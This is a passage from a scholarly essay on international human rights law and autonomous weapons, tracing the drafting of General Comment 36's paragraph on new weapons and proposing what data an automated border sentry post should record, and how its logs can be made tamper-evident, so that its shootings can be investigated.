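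The duty remains an obligation of conduct rather than result, so a state can meet it by taking "appropriate measures" to find the truth, even if those measures fail. The duty also continues during an emergency. Under paragraph 67, states may not use their emergency powers to diminish their measures for investigating and punishing violations of the right to life.

### The connection that the Committee did not make

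The Committee usually included a cross-reference when it wanted paragraphs read together. Paragraphs 27 and 28, on investigation, refer to paragraph 64, on armed conflict, which refers back to them. Paragraph 65 contains no cross-reference, and no other paragraph refers to it.

The drafting history suggests that the Committee separated new weapons from investigation to tidy the draft, though a government lawyer could argue that it kept the subjects apart on purpose. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows that the passage on new weapons stood near the beginning of the draft until 24 October 2018, close to the passages on private forces and less-lethal weapons. Yuval Shany, the rapporteur in charge of the draft, then proposed a new order. The passages on private forces and less-lethal weapons joined the other rules on the use of force by states.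 The passage on new weapons moved to a section on how Article 6 relates to other bodies of law, where Shany thought it would fit better. This reordering is weak evidence of whether investigation matters for autonomous weapons.

At the same meeting, the Committee discussed the rule, now in paragraph 64, that states should disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets. Shany suggested that states should do so only "where possible". Mauro Politi objected that this would exclude autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence from the paragraph, presumably because a state could always claim that it was unable to disclose how its software chose targets. The Committee settled on "in general" instead, which makes that excuse a little harder to use.

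A lawyer can connect the paragraphs through the words "conforms with article 6". The Committee regards investigation as part of what Article 6 protects, so if nobody could properly investigate a weapon's shots, nobody has established that its use conforms with Article 6.

The obvious reply is that the Committee wrote about the weapon's *use*. If the sentry post shoots a man who is about to kill a guard, the shot is lawful regardless of what data the post stored, and any failure to investigate is a separate breach. *McCann* likewise treats the duty not to kill unlawfully and the duty to investigate as separate parts of the right to life.

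But the condition applies before the weapon enters service, when nobody knows which shots it will fire, so a state cannot establish that each one will be lawful. It can only establish something about the whole practice of using the weapon, which includes what happens after a shot. For policing, paragraph 13 supports this answer, because it counts reporting and investigation among the measures that prevent arbitrary killing. This seems the better reading, but it is an inference, and a state could reject it without contradicting anything the Committee wrote.

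Human Rights Watch argues from the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute gross violations of human rights. Paragraph 65 does not mention that right either.

### How the wording changed

In 2016 the draft paragraph was about "lethal autonomous robotics", and the Committee adopted it only provisionally (UN Geneva, 2016). The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016) shows that members could not agree on the final sentence, so they left it in square brackets. Shany had also added a reference to peacetime, and justified it by citing the Dallas police's use of a robot the week before. A person controlled that robot remotely, so his example for extending the paragraph to policing was not an autonomous weapon.

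The Committee finished its first reading in July 2017 and invited comments from states and others. It returned to the paragraph on 3 April 2018, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) summarises the comments. Some states thought that new weapons were a matter for the law of war and outside the Committee's remit. Shany answered that the Committee was concerned with weapons that affect the right to life. Some commenters asked the Committee to delete everything in the brackets, others only the words "developed and". Shany sympathised with the narrower request because he thought it more prudent to address only the use of such weapons.

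Another submission asked the Committee to declare that states should not deploy fully autonomous weapons. Shany did not think such weapons were by definition less compatible with the right to life than weapons in human hands. He argued that machines lack compassion but also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and that they can be more precise. De Frouville thought that a weapon operating without any significant human intervention, and with incalculable consequences, would be incompatible with Article 6. But he wanted the Committee only to describe the problems, since it had no experience of the subject.

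Christof Heyns, who had earlier reported on these weapons as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, replied that stopping there would leave the issue unresolved. He also accepted that there was no consensus for a complete ban. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was reluctant to keep the condition. He said general comments should codify interpretations that the Committee had already reached in its case law, and a number of states wanted the sentence deleted. Two days later, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*, he again warned members not to introduce new obligations for states. The Committee adopted the amended paragraph at that meeting and kept the condition.

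The final wording differs from what members proposed on 3 April in several ways that affect what a state must do.

| Wording proposed or discussed | Final wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "fully autonomous weapons systems" | "autonomous weapon systems" | Systems with some human involvement may also fall under the condition |
| Consider the impact "prior to deployment" | Consider it during study, development, acquisition and adoption | The duty starts while the design can still change |
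| Lawful only under "a normative framework" | Conformity with Article 6 and other relevant norms | A state need not wait for a new treaty |
| "must not be put into operation" | "should not be developed and put into operation" | The condition mentions development but uses a weaker verb |
| "until it is established" | "unless it has been established" | A state can try to meet the condition for one weapon at a time |

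Sarah Cleveland proposed "must" instead of "should". Shany said the Committee would then have to drop the reference to development, and Cleveland answered that "must" would cover development by implication. The Committee kept "should" and the reference to development. In the final paragraph, "must" applies only to the duty to consider a weapon's impact.

When Shany summed up on 3 April, he read out "developed or put into operation", which would discourage each activity separately. The published text also changed "or" to "and", which a state could use to argue that it may develop an autonomous weapon freely as long as it does not field it.

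In the recorded debate on the paragraph that day, members argued about precision, compassion, the arms trade and the limits of their own role. Nobody mentioned investigations, records or evidence. It would therefore be wrong to claim either that the Committee considered a design duty and rejected it or that the members had one in mind.

### Shany's later reading

Six years later, the rapporteur, Shany, linked the general comment's paragraphs on reporting, testing, monitoring, supervision and investigation to autonomous weapons, a connection the general comment itself does not make. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, Shany (2024) accepts that the Committee did not write these paragraphs with autonomous weapons in mind, and that only some of them are binding law. But he thinks they could apply with the necessary changes, and would then require transparency and accountability whenever a state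 uses military artificial intelligence, including decision-support systems as well as weapons that fire on their own.

The necessary changes would be considerable because paragraph 13, like the UN's Basic Principles, assumes an officer who can report what he did. The general comment gives no guidance on what should replace his report when a machine fires.

Shany also writes that paragraph 65 "calls for a moratorium" on developing, deploying and using autonomous weapons until someone establishes that they are compatible with international law. The word "moratorium" is defensible, because under paragraph 65 the weapon stays out of service by default, and the endnote to the condition cites Heyns's 2013 report, which called for national moratoria.

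"Moratorium" is still too strong a word. A moratorium normally suspends an activity for everyone until some event ends the suspension. Cleveland's "until" would have suited that idea, but Shany himself proposed replacing it with "unless". Under the final wording, one state could decide, without any institution's agreement, that it had established the lawfulness of one weapon in one setting, and put it into service while every other state held back. The wording also uses "should", which is weaker than "must".

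A moratorium on development would also be circular. Nobody can establish how a weapon behaves without building something to test, so a state that could not develop the weapon could never meet the condition for developing it. The word "and" in "developed and put into operation" allows a reading that avoids this problem. On that reading, engineers may build and test a prototype, but the state should not put the weapon into service until it has shown that its use would be lawful. "A condition on putting the weapon into service" would then be a more accurate description than "moratorium".

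Elsewhere in the article, Shany is more cautious. He writes that the Committee called for extra care rather than an outright ban. He does not rule out that future autonomous weapons could be compatible with human rights law, once there is enough evidence of how well they comply and adequate safeguards are in place. The safeguards he lists are transparency, supervision beforehand, control in real time and accountability afterwards.

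Good records from an auditable weapon would help with transparency and with accountability afterwards, but they would not give anyone control while it is firing. If a state needs all the safeguards Shany lists, as his wording suggests, records could not replace human control. However, he is describing conditions under which such weapons might become acceptable, and does not claim that paragraph 65 already contains them.

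### Two other general comments

The Committee was more direct in its next general comment, General Comment 37 (2020). Under paragraph 95, states must never use fully autonomous weapons to police assemblies if the weapons can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. If the man at the fence had been part of a crowd demonstrating there, the Committee would have ruled out the post altogether. Because he was alone, whether the post was permissible depends on what the state had established.

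In its General Comment 3 of 2015, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, had already called for meaningful human control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force. Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36 contains no such requirement. Both of the other texts concern human involvement rather than evidence, so they support an argument for a human decision more than an argument for better records.

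### How much weight paragraph 65 can bear

A general comment does not bind states as the Covenant does. According to a summary by UN Geneva (2016), the Committee intends its general comments to help states fulfil their obligations. Lawyers take these comments seriously because the Committee monitors the Covenant, and the comments carry the most weight when they summarize its decisions in past cases.

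Paragraph 65 is weak by that measure. Its two endnotes cite the treaty rule on weapons reviews and Heyns's report, but no case that the Committee had decided. Some members were uneasy about this. Yadh Ben Achour remarked that the Committee sometimes set new rules without any case law and sometimes refused to, for fear of acting like a legislature. Heyns disagreed that it was setting a new standard here. He thought the condition only reaffirmed that states must use autonomous weapons in conformity with international law. If he was right, the condition has a firm legal basis but adds less to existing law than campaigners might hope.

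The record does not list the states that objected to the paragraph on new weapons. Shany gave the UN Human Rights Committee a summary of states' comments on the draft in October 2018. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had objected to another paragraph, on wars of aggression. Canada wanted it deleted, and the other two thought the Committee was exceeding its mandate. France did not mind the Committee discussing the subject but found the draft too broad. These objections were not about autonomous weapons, but a government that thinks the Committee has no authority over war is unlikely to defer to it on weapons used in war. The same objection would be harder to make about a sentry post on a peacetime border, where the state is policing and human rights law plainly applies.

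The Committee can return to the subject whenever it reviews the reports that states must submit under the Covenant. Shany regards those reviews as a unique opportunity to refine the rules on military artificial intelligence. The Committee could ask a state with armed posts on its border how it established that their use conforms with Article 6, and what data an investigator would find stored in a post after a shooting.

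## What an auditable weapon must record

A state can say what data its sentry posts store only if somebody decided what to store before the state bought them. Every part of the post at the fence produces data that an investigator might want, and an engineer has to choose which data to keep, in what form and for how long. The specification should include any data that investigators might need to answer any of the four questions about the man's death.

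### A specification for the sentry post

| Question | What the post must store | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Original video, thermal images and sound from before, during and after the shot | They cannot see whether he ran, stopped or raised his hands |
| What happened? | Each warning, with its wording, language and time | They cannot tell whether he had a chance to obey |
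| What happened? | Each command to the gun and each round fired | They cannot separate a decision to fire from a fault in the gun |
| Why? | The exact input to the classifier | They cannot repeat the classification |
| Why? | The version of the software and the model | They may test a different program from the one that killed him |
| Why? | The target profile, which describes what the post may attack | They cannot tell whether the post misapplied its instructions or followed bad ones |
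| Why? | Confidence scores and the threshold for firing | They cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one |
| Was it justified? | Alternatives that the software rejected | They cannot tell whether the post could have done anything short of shooting |
| Who answers for it? | Orders and settings, with the name of whoever approved them | They cannot trace the shot to the people who made it possible |
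| Who answers for it? | Every human action and its time | They cannot tell who was on duty or who could have intervened |
| Who answers for it? | Maintenance, repairs and updates | They cannot tell whether a dirty lens or a new update caused the mistake |

Scientists who let software steer their computations also need to explain why an automated process took one path and not another. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) proposes recording much the same data for this purpose: the model's version, the exact input and any preprocessing, the confidence estimate, the decision rule and the resulting action.

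The weapon must record the original video and the classifier's input separately, because the software may shrink, crop or brighten an image before classifying it. A branch that anyone would recognise in the video could be a grey smudge in the classifier's input. A judge needs the video to assess the shot, and an engineer needs the classifier's input to repeat the classification.

With the exact input and the right version of the software, investigators can run the classification again. They can also experiment, for instance by erasing the branch from the image and checking whether the software still finds a rifle. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes tools that rebuild a failed model's state from recovered data for this purpose. It also cites work that treats randomness in AI agents' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction, because the same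 input can produce different decisions. The post should therefore store any random values its software used. If that is not enough to reproduce the shot, investigators can run the case many times and report how often the software fires.

The state has to keep the program itself, and a computer that can run it, because a version number is useless if the manufacturer has deleted that version. This matters more for software that changes after it enters service. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* contrasts such software with that of older weapons, which stayed largely fixed, and argues that legal reviews now depend heavily on whether the software is predictable, explainable and traceable.

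Confidence scores are easy to misread. If the man at the fence scored 0.71 as an armed attacker, that means about 71 out of 100 such people are armed only if tests have shown that scores of 0.71 are right about that often. The score is more useful alongside the firing threshold. If the post fires at 0.70, investigators can see that the man's score barely passed. If the settings log shows that an engineer lowered the threshold from 0.90 the week before, they know to question that engineer.

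To decide whether the shot was absolutely necessary, investigators must know what else the post could have done, such as repeating its warning, switching on a floodlight, calling a patrol or holding its fire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log rejected plans along with inputs, outputs and outcomes. If the post's software never evaluated any option except firing, the log will contain no rejected alternatives, and investigators can identify that as a design flaw.

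The post should store the commands it sends to its parts separately from what the parts do. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for robot flight recorders that has one field for the position a controller demands of a motor and another for the position the motor reaches. A microphone can provide the same check for a loudspeaker. Without one, the log could show a warning in the man's own language even though the loudspeaker was broken that night.

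A guard's absence is harder to record than his pressing a button. The post's records can show that nobody was watching the screen only if guards log in and out and the system regularly checks that they are still there. Other relevant people may never have visited the fence, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) extends traceability to designers and developers as well as operators. In practice, that means keeping the manufacturer's records of how it trained and tested the model.

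In war, the post might also receive a target's position from a drone or a satellite. Investigators would need the imported image and proof of its origin. The law of war requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target before they attack, and *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that cryptographic proof of origin changes what is feasible. A commander who ignored available proof would find it harder to blame a fake image.

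These data could still be of little use if they were spread across eleven logs in eleven formats. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on automated decisions in general, argues that it should be possible to understand a decision from a single record made at the time, and that the record's organisation matters as well as its contents. The sentry post would therefore assemble one file for each shot when it fires, with links to the longer logs.

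### Making the records trustworthy

A complete record can still mislead if its parts keep different times. Suppose the loudspeaker's clock runs six seconds behind the gun's. The post warns the man at 02:10:00 and shoots him at 02:10:04, but the loudspeaker's log puts the warning at 02:09:54. He seems to have had ten seconds to obey when he had four. All the parts should take their time from one clock, and the recorder should log any difference it measures between their times. In Winfield and his colleagues' draft standard, the recorder stores the robot's time next to its own in case the two disagree.

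Someone might also change the record on purpose. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and changing even one character of the file produces a different number. In a hash chain, the program calculates each record's hash from that record and the hash before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on software that tests computer networks by attacking them, writes this as

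*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*ᵢ is the current record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, *H* is the hash function and the two bars mean that the program joins the record and the previous hash together.

A toy hash chain is simple enough to check by hand. Each new hash is the remainder after dividing a number by 97. That number is the record's number followed by the previous hash, written as two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 50.

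| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warnings played | 1 | 150 divided by 97 leaves 53 | 53 |
| 2. Confidence that he was armed, in per cent | 71 | 7153 divided by 97 leaves 72 | 72 |
| 3. Rounds fired | 3 | 372 divided by 97 leaves 81 | 81 |

Suppose an engineer changes 71 to 91 to make the mistake look more excusable. An investigator who repeats the calculation divides 9153 by 97 and gets a remainder of 35, but the stored hash is 72, so she knows something is wrong. If the engineer has also replaced 72 with 35, the mismatch appears in the third record instead, where she divides 335 by 97 and gets a remainder of 44, but the stored hash is 81. The engineer has to recalculate every later hash to hide one change.

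With only three records, he can do that in a minute. The new hashes would be 53, 35 and 44, and the chain would be consistent. A real hash function makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same hash, but anyone who controls the whole log can still rebuild the chain. *From Capability to Assurance* therefore requires the system to anchor its hashes outside itself from time to time, for example in a store that nobody can overwrite or in a public log. If the post had sent its last hash, 81, to an independent body just after it fired, the mismatch with the engineer's 44 would reveal the tampering.

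If the post sends a hash once an hour, someone with access to the post may have most of an hour to rewrite the latest records unnoticed, so it should send one immediately after every shot. An outside copy of the hash also makes it possible to detect whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log, because the shortened chain would still look valid on its own.

A digital signature shows which device produced a record. The post signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the protection when it says that signing every action of an AI agent and combining the records in a tree of hashes guarantees that nobody can alter or disown them afterwards. Someone who steals the key can sign a false record, and hashes expose changes but do not prevent them. Neither technique can show that a record was true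 to begin with. If a camera pointed the wrong way, the post would still sign and hash a video of an empty field.

### Sealed records and an outside body

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, combined most of these techniques in a proposal for weapons. They wanted a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones, and they recognized that an army could make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous by changing its software. Inspectors could hardly prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous mode, but they could check afterwards that a person had controlled a particular attack.

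The state would keep a record of each attack: what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A sealed device on the console would store a hash of this record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because outsiders would know exactly how it works. A second glass box on the weapon would log when it fired. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes during visits, but the state would keep the records, so the organisation would learn nothing about the state's tactics.

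At the fence, two such boxes would show which mode the gun was in. If the box on the gun had logged a shot at 2:10 and the box on the console had logged no command before it, no guard at that console had fired. But Gubrud and Altmann designed their record to prove that a person had decided, so it does not include how a machine reached a decision by itself. To use the same seal for an autonomous weapon, a state would have to add most of the "why" entries from the specification.

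Gubrud and Altmann recognise that an identity code on a physical key proves only that somebody used the key. A guard might have lent his to a colleague, which is presumably why they also wanted the video of the operator's hands. They admit that even with the video, proving who gave a command is difficult.

If an outside body holds only hashes and the state claims to have lost a file, the hash can prove that the file existed but cannot show what it recorded about the man at the fence. A government may refuse to share more than hashes when its army is at war. A border police force in peacetime has fewer secrets to protect, so it could reasonably send the full record of every shot to an independent prosecutor or police ombudsman. Whoever receives the data must also have the power to act on it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit logs with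 aircraft black boxes but adds that automatically collected evidence is only an input to an audit, which still depends on the auditor's authority and independence.

### What storage would cost

A shortage of storage probably does not excuse a post that overwrites its memory every hour. As an illustration, four video streams of 8 megabits per second each would together produce 4 megabytes per second. That is 14.4 gigabytes an hour, or about 1.04 terabytes in 72 hours, which fits on one ordinary two-terabyte drive. A drive that can survive heat, frost and gunfire will cost more, but the extra expense is probably small compared with the price of an armed sentry post.

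The classifier's exact input needs more storage, because compressing it could change the classifier's result. If the software examines ten uncompressed colour images a second, each 640 pixels square, they fill about 44 gigabytes an hour, three times as much as all the video. Keeping every image would be wasteful, so the post could keep them only while it was tracking a person, which would take about three-quarters of a gigabyte a minute.

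Sending everything to headquarters would need a permanent 32-megabit connection for each post. Sending the hashes continuously and the video only after a shot would be more practical. Half an hour of video, fifteen minutes on either side of the shot, comes to 7.2 gigabytes, which takes 96 minutes to send over a 10-megabit connection. If the post fired at 2:10 and started sending at 2:25, an independent office would have the whole video shortly after 4:00.

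Different records need different retention periods. The post can overwrite ordinary video after 72 hours, which also limits how long it stores the movements of people who live nearby. Any shot, whether or not it hits anyone, should automatically lock the data from just before and after it, and the unit that runs the posts should not be able to unlock that data. It may have to be kept for decades, because cases like Tarık Ataykaya's and Pearse Jordan's can stay open for many years. Settings, duty rosters, updates and old software versions take up little space, and the state should keep them at least as long as any shot record that depends on them.

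### Weapons that destroy their own records

Records are easy to recover from a sentry post, which stays where the state put it and is normally intact after it fires. An expendable drone destroys its cameras, computer and memory when it blows up its target. A recorder tough enough to survive the explosion might be too heavy for a small drone, and it would probably land in enemy territory.

A radio link would help, but the enemy may jam it, and some drones fly without one. Sending a hash would not help, because a hash can only verify a record that still exists. A drone with a weak link should send a few still images with its classification and confidence score. At 100 kilobits per second, a 100-kilobyte image takes eight seconds to send, so a drone that selects its target in the last three seconds could not send even one.

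The launch unit can always keep the records from before the launch on the ground, including a copy of the drone's software, its target profile, the area and time limits set for it, and the names of the people who approved and launched it. With these, investigators could work out who was responsible for the mission, but they would still not know why the drone attacked one car and not the one behind it. A second drone filming from a distance could show what happened at the car but not what the attacking drone's software computed.

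In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, with a rule that would partly solve this problem, although the rule's evident purpose is human control. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could select and attack only targets that an authorised operator had selected beforehand. The ground unit could therefore record an earlier human selection for any lawful attack made without a link. However, the bill's wording seems to let the operator select a general class of targets in advance. If the operator had chosen "trucks", investigators would find a record of that choice but not of why the drone picked a particular truck.

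### Recorders that already exist

Aviation has the longest experience with such records. According to Winfield and his colleagues, larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958, which at first stored little more than navigation data and the movements of the controls. Modern ones record more than a thousand parameters, including the autopilot settings that pilots choose. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, before overwriting the oldest data. A 30-second record might cover a car crash, but at the fence it could leave out the man's approach and any warning he had received.

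Many models of Taser, the electric stun weapon, store the time and length of each discharge. Many also scatter small tags printed with the cartridge's serial number when they fire. These features provide the kind of link between a cartridge and a weapon that the prosecutor in Diyarbakır lacked, so makers of police weapons have already solved a simple version of the problem. But a Taser does not log why an officer fired it, because investigators can ask the officer.

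The idea of a flight recorder for robots comes from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), which argued that the recorder would be critical to discovering how and why a robot had caused an accident. Their research group built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, before writing a 2022 draft standard. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes both versions.

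That draft is a useful starting point for a weapon's recorder, but a buyer who copied it unchanged would get very little, because apart from housekeeping entries such as the time and a checksum, every field for the robot's operating data is optional, including the camera images and the field for a decision and its reason. This flexibility makes sense for social robots, which differ widely in their sensors, but a weapon's specification would have to make most of these fields compulsory. The checksum is also not cryptographic, so it can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record on purpose can calculate a new one.

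The draft also makes the recorder passive, so that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. This keeps a faulty recorder from disturbing the robot, but it also means that a recorder whose memory is full or broken cannot stop a gun from firing. For a post on a peacetime border, the state should probably add a separate device that locks the gun whenever recording fails, though an army under attack would have good reason to refuse one.

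IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. A buyer could require one of those levels in a contract, but the standard is otherwise voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it may not cover weapons. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Article 12, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging that lets regulators check whether a system worked as intended. That duty will apply once the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect. The Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably claim that exclusion for its sentry posts, even though the posts police civilians. The paper also finds a gap between general calls for traceability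 and the tamper-evident logs that would satisfy them.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that international rules already require carmakers to trace vehicle software from end to end, while robots and drones have no equivalent requirement. It recommends tamper-evident logs of what these machines perceive, decide and do, and predicts that regulators will otherwise act only after an accident forces them to. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used an imagined targeting system to test American policy on buying military software. It rated the policy's coverage of cybersecurity and traceability as partial, with traceability the weaker of the two. The policy had no specific requirements for protecting training data and model files or for vetting models from outside suppliers.

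Schiff's bill would go much further and come close to making the design duty law. Every covered weapon would have to keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack. If the Department of Defense could not attest that a weapon already in use complied, the department would have to stop using it.

The bill still has gaps. It requires weapons to be auditable and explainable to cleared Defense Department staff "to the greatest extent possible", but gives outside investigators no access. It would not apply to a police force. It also exempts software whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so if a guard fired on such software's advice, the most important record might be missing. The bill requires the department to report every year on gaps in its auditing and forensics infrastructure, so its drafters apparently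 do not expect the department to have everything it needs.

### When a complete record does not explain the shot

Even if the post met every requirement, the sister might not learn why her brother died. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed that a black box would allow an investigator to discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. The claim is plausible for the kind of robot the paper considered, which would have a separate program for ethical reasoning. The box could log that program's steps, and an investigator could go through them to find the bad one.

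A neural network, the usual technology for recognising objects in images, by contrast multiplies and adds millions of numbers, and no single step corresponds to a thought such as "that is a rifle". The post could store all of those numbers, and investigators could reproduce the result perfectly, without being able to give a reason for it. If they erased the branch from the image and the score fell from 0.71 to 0.12, they would have good evidence that the branch caused the mistake, but they would still not know why the network classified this branch as a rifle and not the thousands it had processed before.

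Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a model's output, but *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, notes that nobody has yet evaluated their value as forensic evidence. A prosecutor who relied on one of these methods could expect the defence to ask how often it is wrong. Software that writes out its reasoning in words does not solve the problem, because the text is another output of the model and may not describe the calculation that led to the shot.

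Human Rights Watch cites a demanding standard from the Montreal Declaration, a set of AI principles, under which an explanation should take the same form as the justification we would expect from a person making that kind of decision. The group also proposes banning complex weapons whose machine-learning algorithms would produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. A less drastic approach is to judge each weapon by what investigators can do with its records in tests.

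The specification can at least require written reasons from the people who control the settings. An engineer who lowers the firing threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 should have to enter their name and a sentence explaining the change before the post accepts it. If the explanation is "too many missed alarms in fog", investigators can test it against the weather, the earlier alarms and the engineer's testimony.

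## Are killings by machines easier to investigate than police shootings?

A sentry post that met this specification would give investigators far more data than they usually have after a police shooting. Some defenders of autonomous weapons count this as a reason to build them. If these defenders are right, a state could cite the duty to investigate as grounds for replacing its border guards with machines.

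### What machines could do better

After a police shooting, the officer who fired is often the most important witness and has the most to lose. He has to remember a few frightening seconds and may fill gaps in his memory with things he hears later. In 1998 an Amsterdam police officer shot a young man dead. Nobody separated the officer from his partner afterwards, and nobody questioned either of them for nearly three days. In *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found no evidence that they had colluded but held that failing to reduce the risk was a significant shortcoming in itself.

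Other witnesses may be missing, or unwilling to testify or report what they saw. The sergeant who shot Pearse Jordan never appeared at the inquest. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. In it, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

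Unlike a guard, an automated sentry post has no career or comrades to protect by hiding what happened. It stores its data within seconds, before anyone can influence the record of what it detected. It can also record every shot, including misses that a guard might not report.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for UN talks on these weapons, makes this case most directly. It argues that automatic logs could help investigators examine how a weapon performed and how people used it. Software could also flag unusual incidents for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments. At the fence, it could send an alert whenever a post fired at someone whose score had barely passed the threshold, even if no family complained.

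Investigators can also run experiments on software that they cannot run on a guard. They could run the post's classifier on thousands of test images of people carrying branches and count how many it marked as armed. If it often made that mistake, they would have found a danger to everyone who walks near the fence. They cannot put a guard through the same night repeatedly to learn whether he made a freak error or would usually have fired.

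In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassóli (2014) defends autonomy partly because he thinks it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from someone who builds a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle. His argument is not about investigations, but if the important choices move to a workplace, much of the evidence moves there too. An engineer who chooses a firing threshold has time to write down why, and probably has emails and meeting notes about it.

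### What Arkin and Heyns actually claim

Arkin mainly argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he adds that they could provide evidence. This is an argument for using robots to monitor soldiers, which unarmed robots with cameras could do equally well.

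His work on a weapon's own decisions is more relevant to the fence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed a "responsibility advisor" for armed robots. Before a mission, the operator has to read each rule that obliges the robot to fire, accept the rules one by one and type their name. During the mission, the software sets a variable that permits or forbids firing, and people can reverse it:

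*final permission* = *software's permission* ⊕ *human override*

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the gun may fire if the software permits it or a person overrides the software, but not both. If the gun fired and the log shows no override, an investigator can infer from the formula that the software gave permission. An override that forces the robot to fire needs two people, and the system immediately reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Paul Hyman, a science and technology writer, that he hoped these reports would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

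These reports would not have helped at the fence, because the post's own software permitted the shot and nobody overrode it. The design notifies lawyers of human overrides, but not of ordinary shots that turn out to be mistakes.

Arkin and colleagues also argue that investigators could know a robot's "beliefs" and perhaps even inspect them. They limit this claim to robots that represent their beliefs explicitly and do not learn. A rule such as "do not fire at an unarmed person" is easy to inspect, but applying it requires determining whether a person is armed. If a neural network does this, the log could show that the weapon followed the rule but wrongly classified the person as armed. *Robots and Respect* observes that people may have to hypothesise, case by case, about the "reasons" for what a complex autonomous weapon does, and gives machine learning as a leading example.

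Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, gives some support to the view that killings by machines are easier to investigate. He wrote that designers can program robots to leave a "digital trail", which potentially allows better scrutiny than is often possible with soldiers. But the trail depends on how the robot is designed, and he presents better scrutiny only as a possibility. He later suggests requiring recording devices as a condition of using such weapons, with a compulsory review of all footage whenever they kill, regardless of who was killed. He would hardly need to propose this if autonomous weapons left a useful trail by default. He also warns that even a person supervising a robot may have no practical access to the information behind its decisions.

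### Whose record it is

Replacing an officer with an automated sentry post removes the shooter's motive to protect a career, but the officials who bought the post and the engineers who set it up still have that motive. Investigators of a police shooting worry that the officer will lie, while the worry after a shooting by a machine is that the agency under investigation will keep, select and interpret the data. Lodging hashes of the data with an outside body can expose tampering, but it cannot make a ministry hand over a video or explain it honestly.

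The public may learn little from a state's drone cameras. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter collecting the work of UN experts on unlawful killings, quotes a 2010 report by Philip Alston on American strikes. Surveillance is one of the main purposes of these aircraft, yet Alston found that outsiders could not verify how accurate the strikes were. Reports of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from about 20, according to anonymous American officials, to many hundreds. Heyns, his successor, noted that a state can easily withhold details of drone targeting from the public.

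Even an honest agency can hand over only what its sensors could detect. On a cold night, a thermal camera would show the man at the fence as a warm shape holding something long and cold. An unfired rifle and a branch would look much the same. A guard might have noticed that the man was limping or calling out a name, but the post would record the call only if its microphone could pick it up.

The sensors that provide the data for the decision to fire also provide the evidence about it. If dirt on the lens led the classifier to label the branch a rifle, a judge who sees the same footage may also take it for a rifle. Investigators therefore need a source that the post did not use in the decision to fire, such as a camera on the next post.

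### The limits of running it again

Investigators who repeat the classification with the same software, settings and input may still get a slightly different score on another computer, because computers round numbers and some add them in a different order each time. The difference would normally be far smaller than the gap between the man's score of 0.71 and the threshold of 0.70. It would matter only if the score were almost equal to the threshold.

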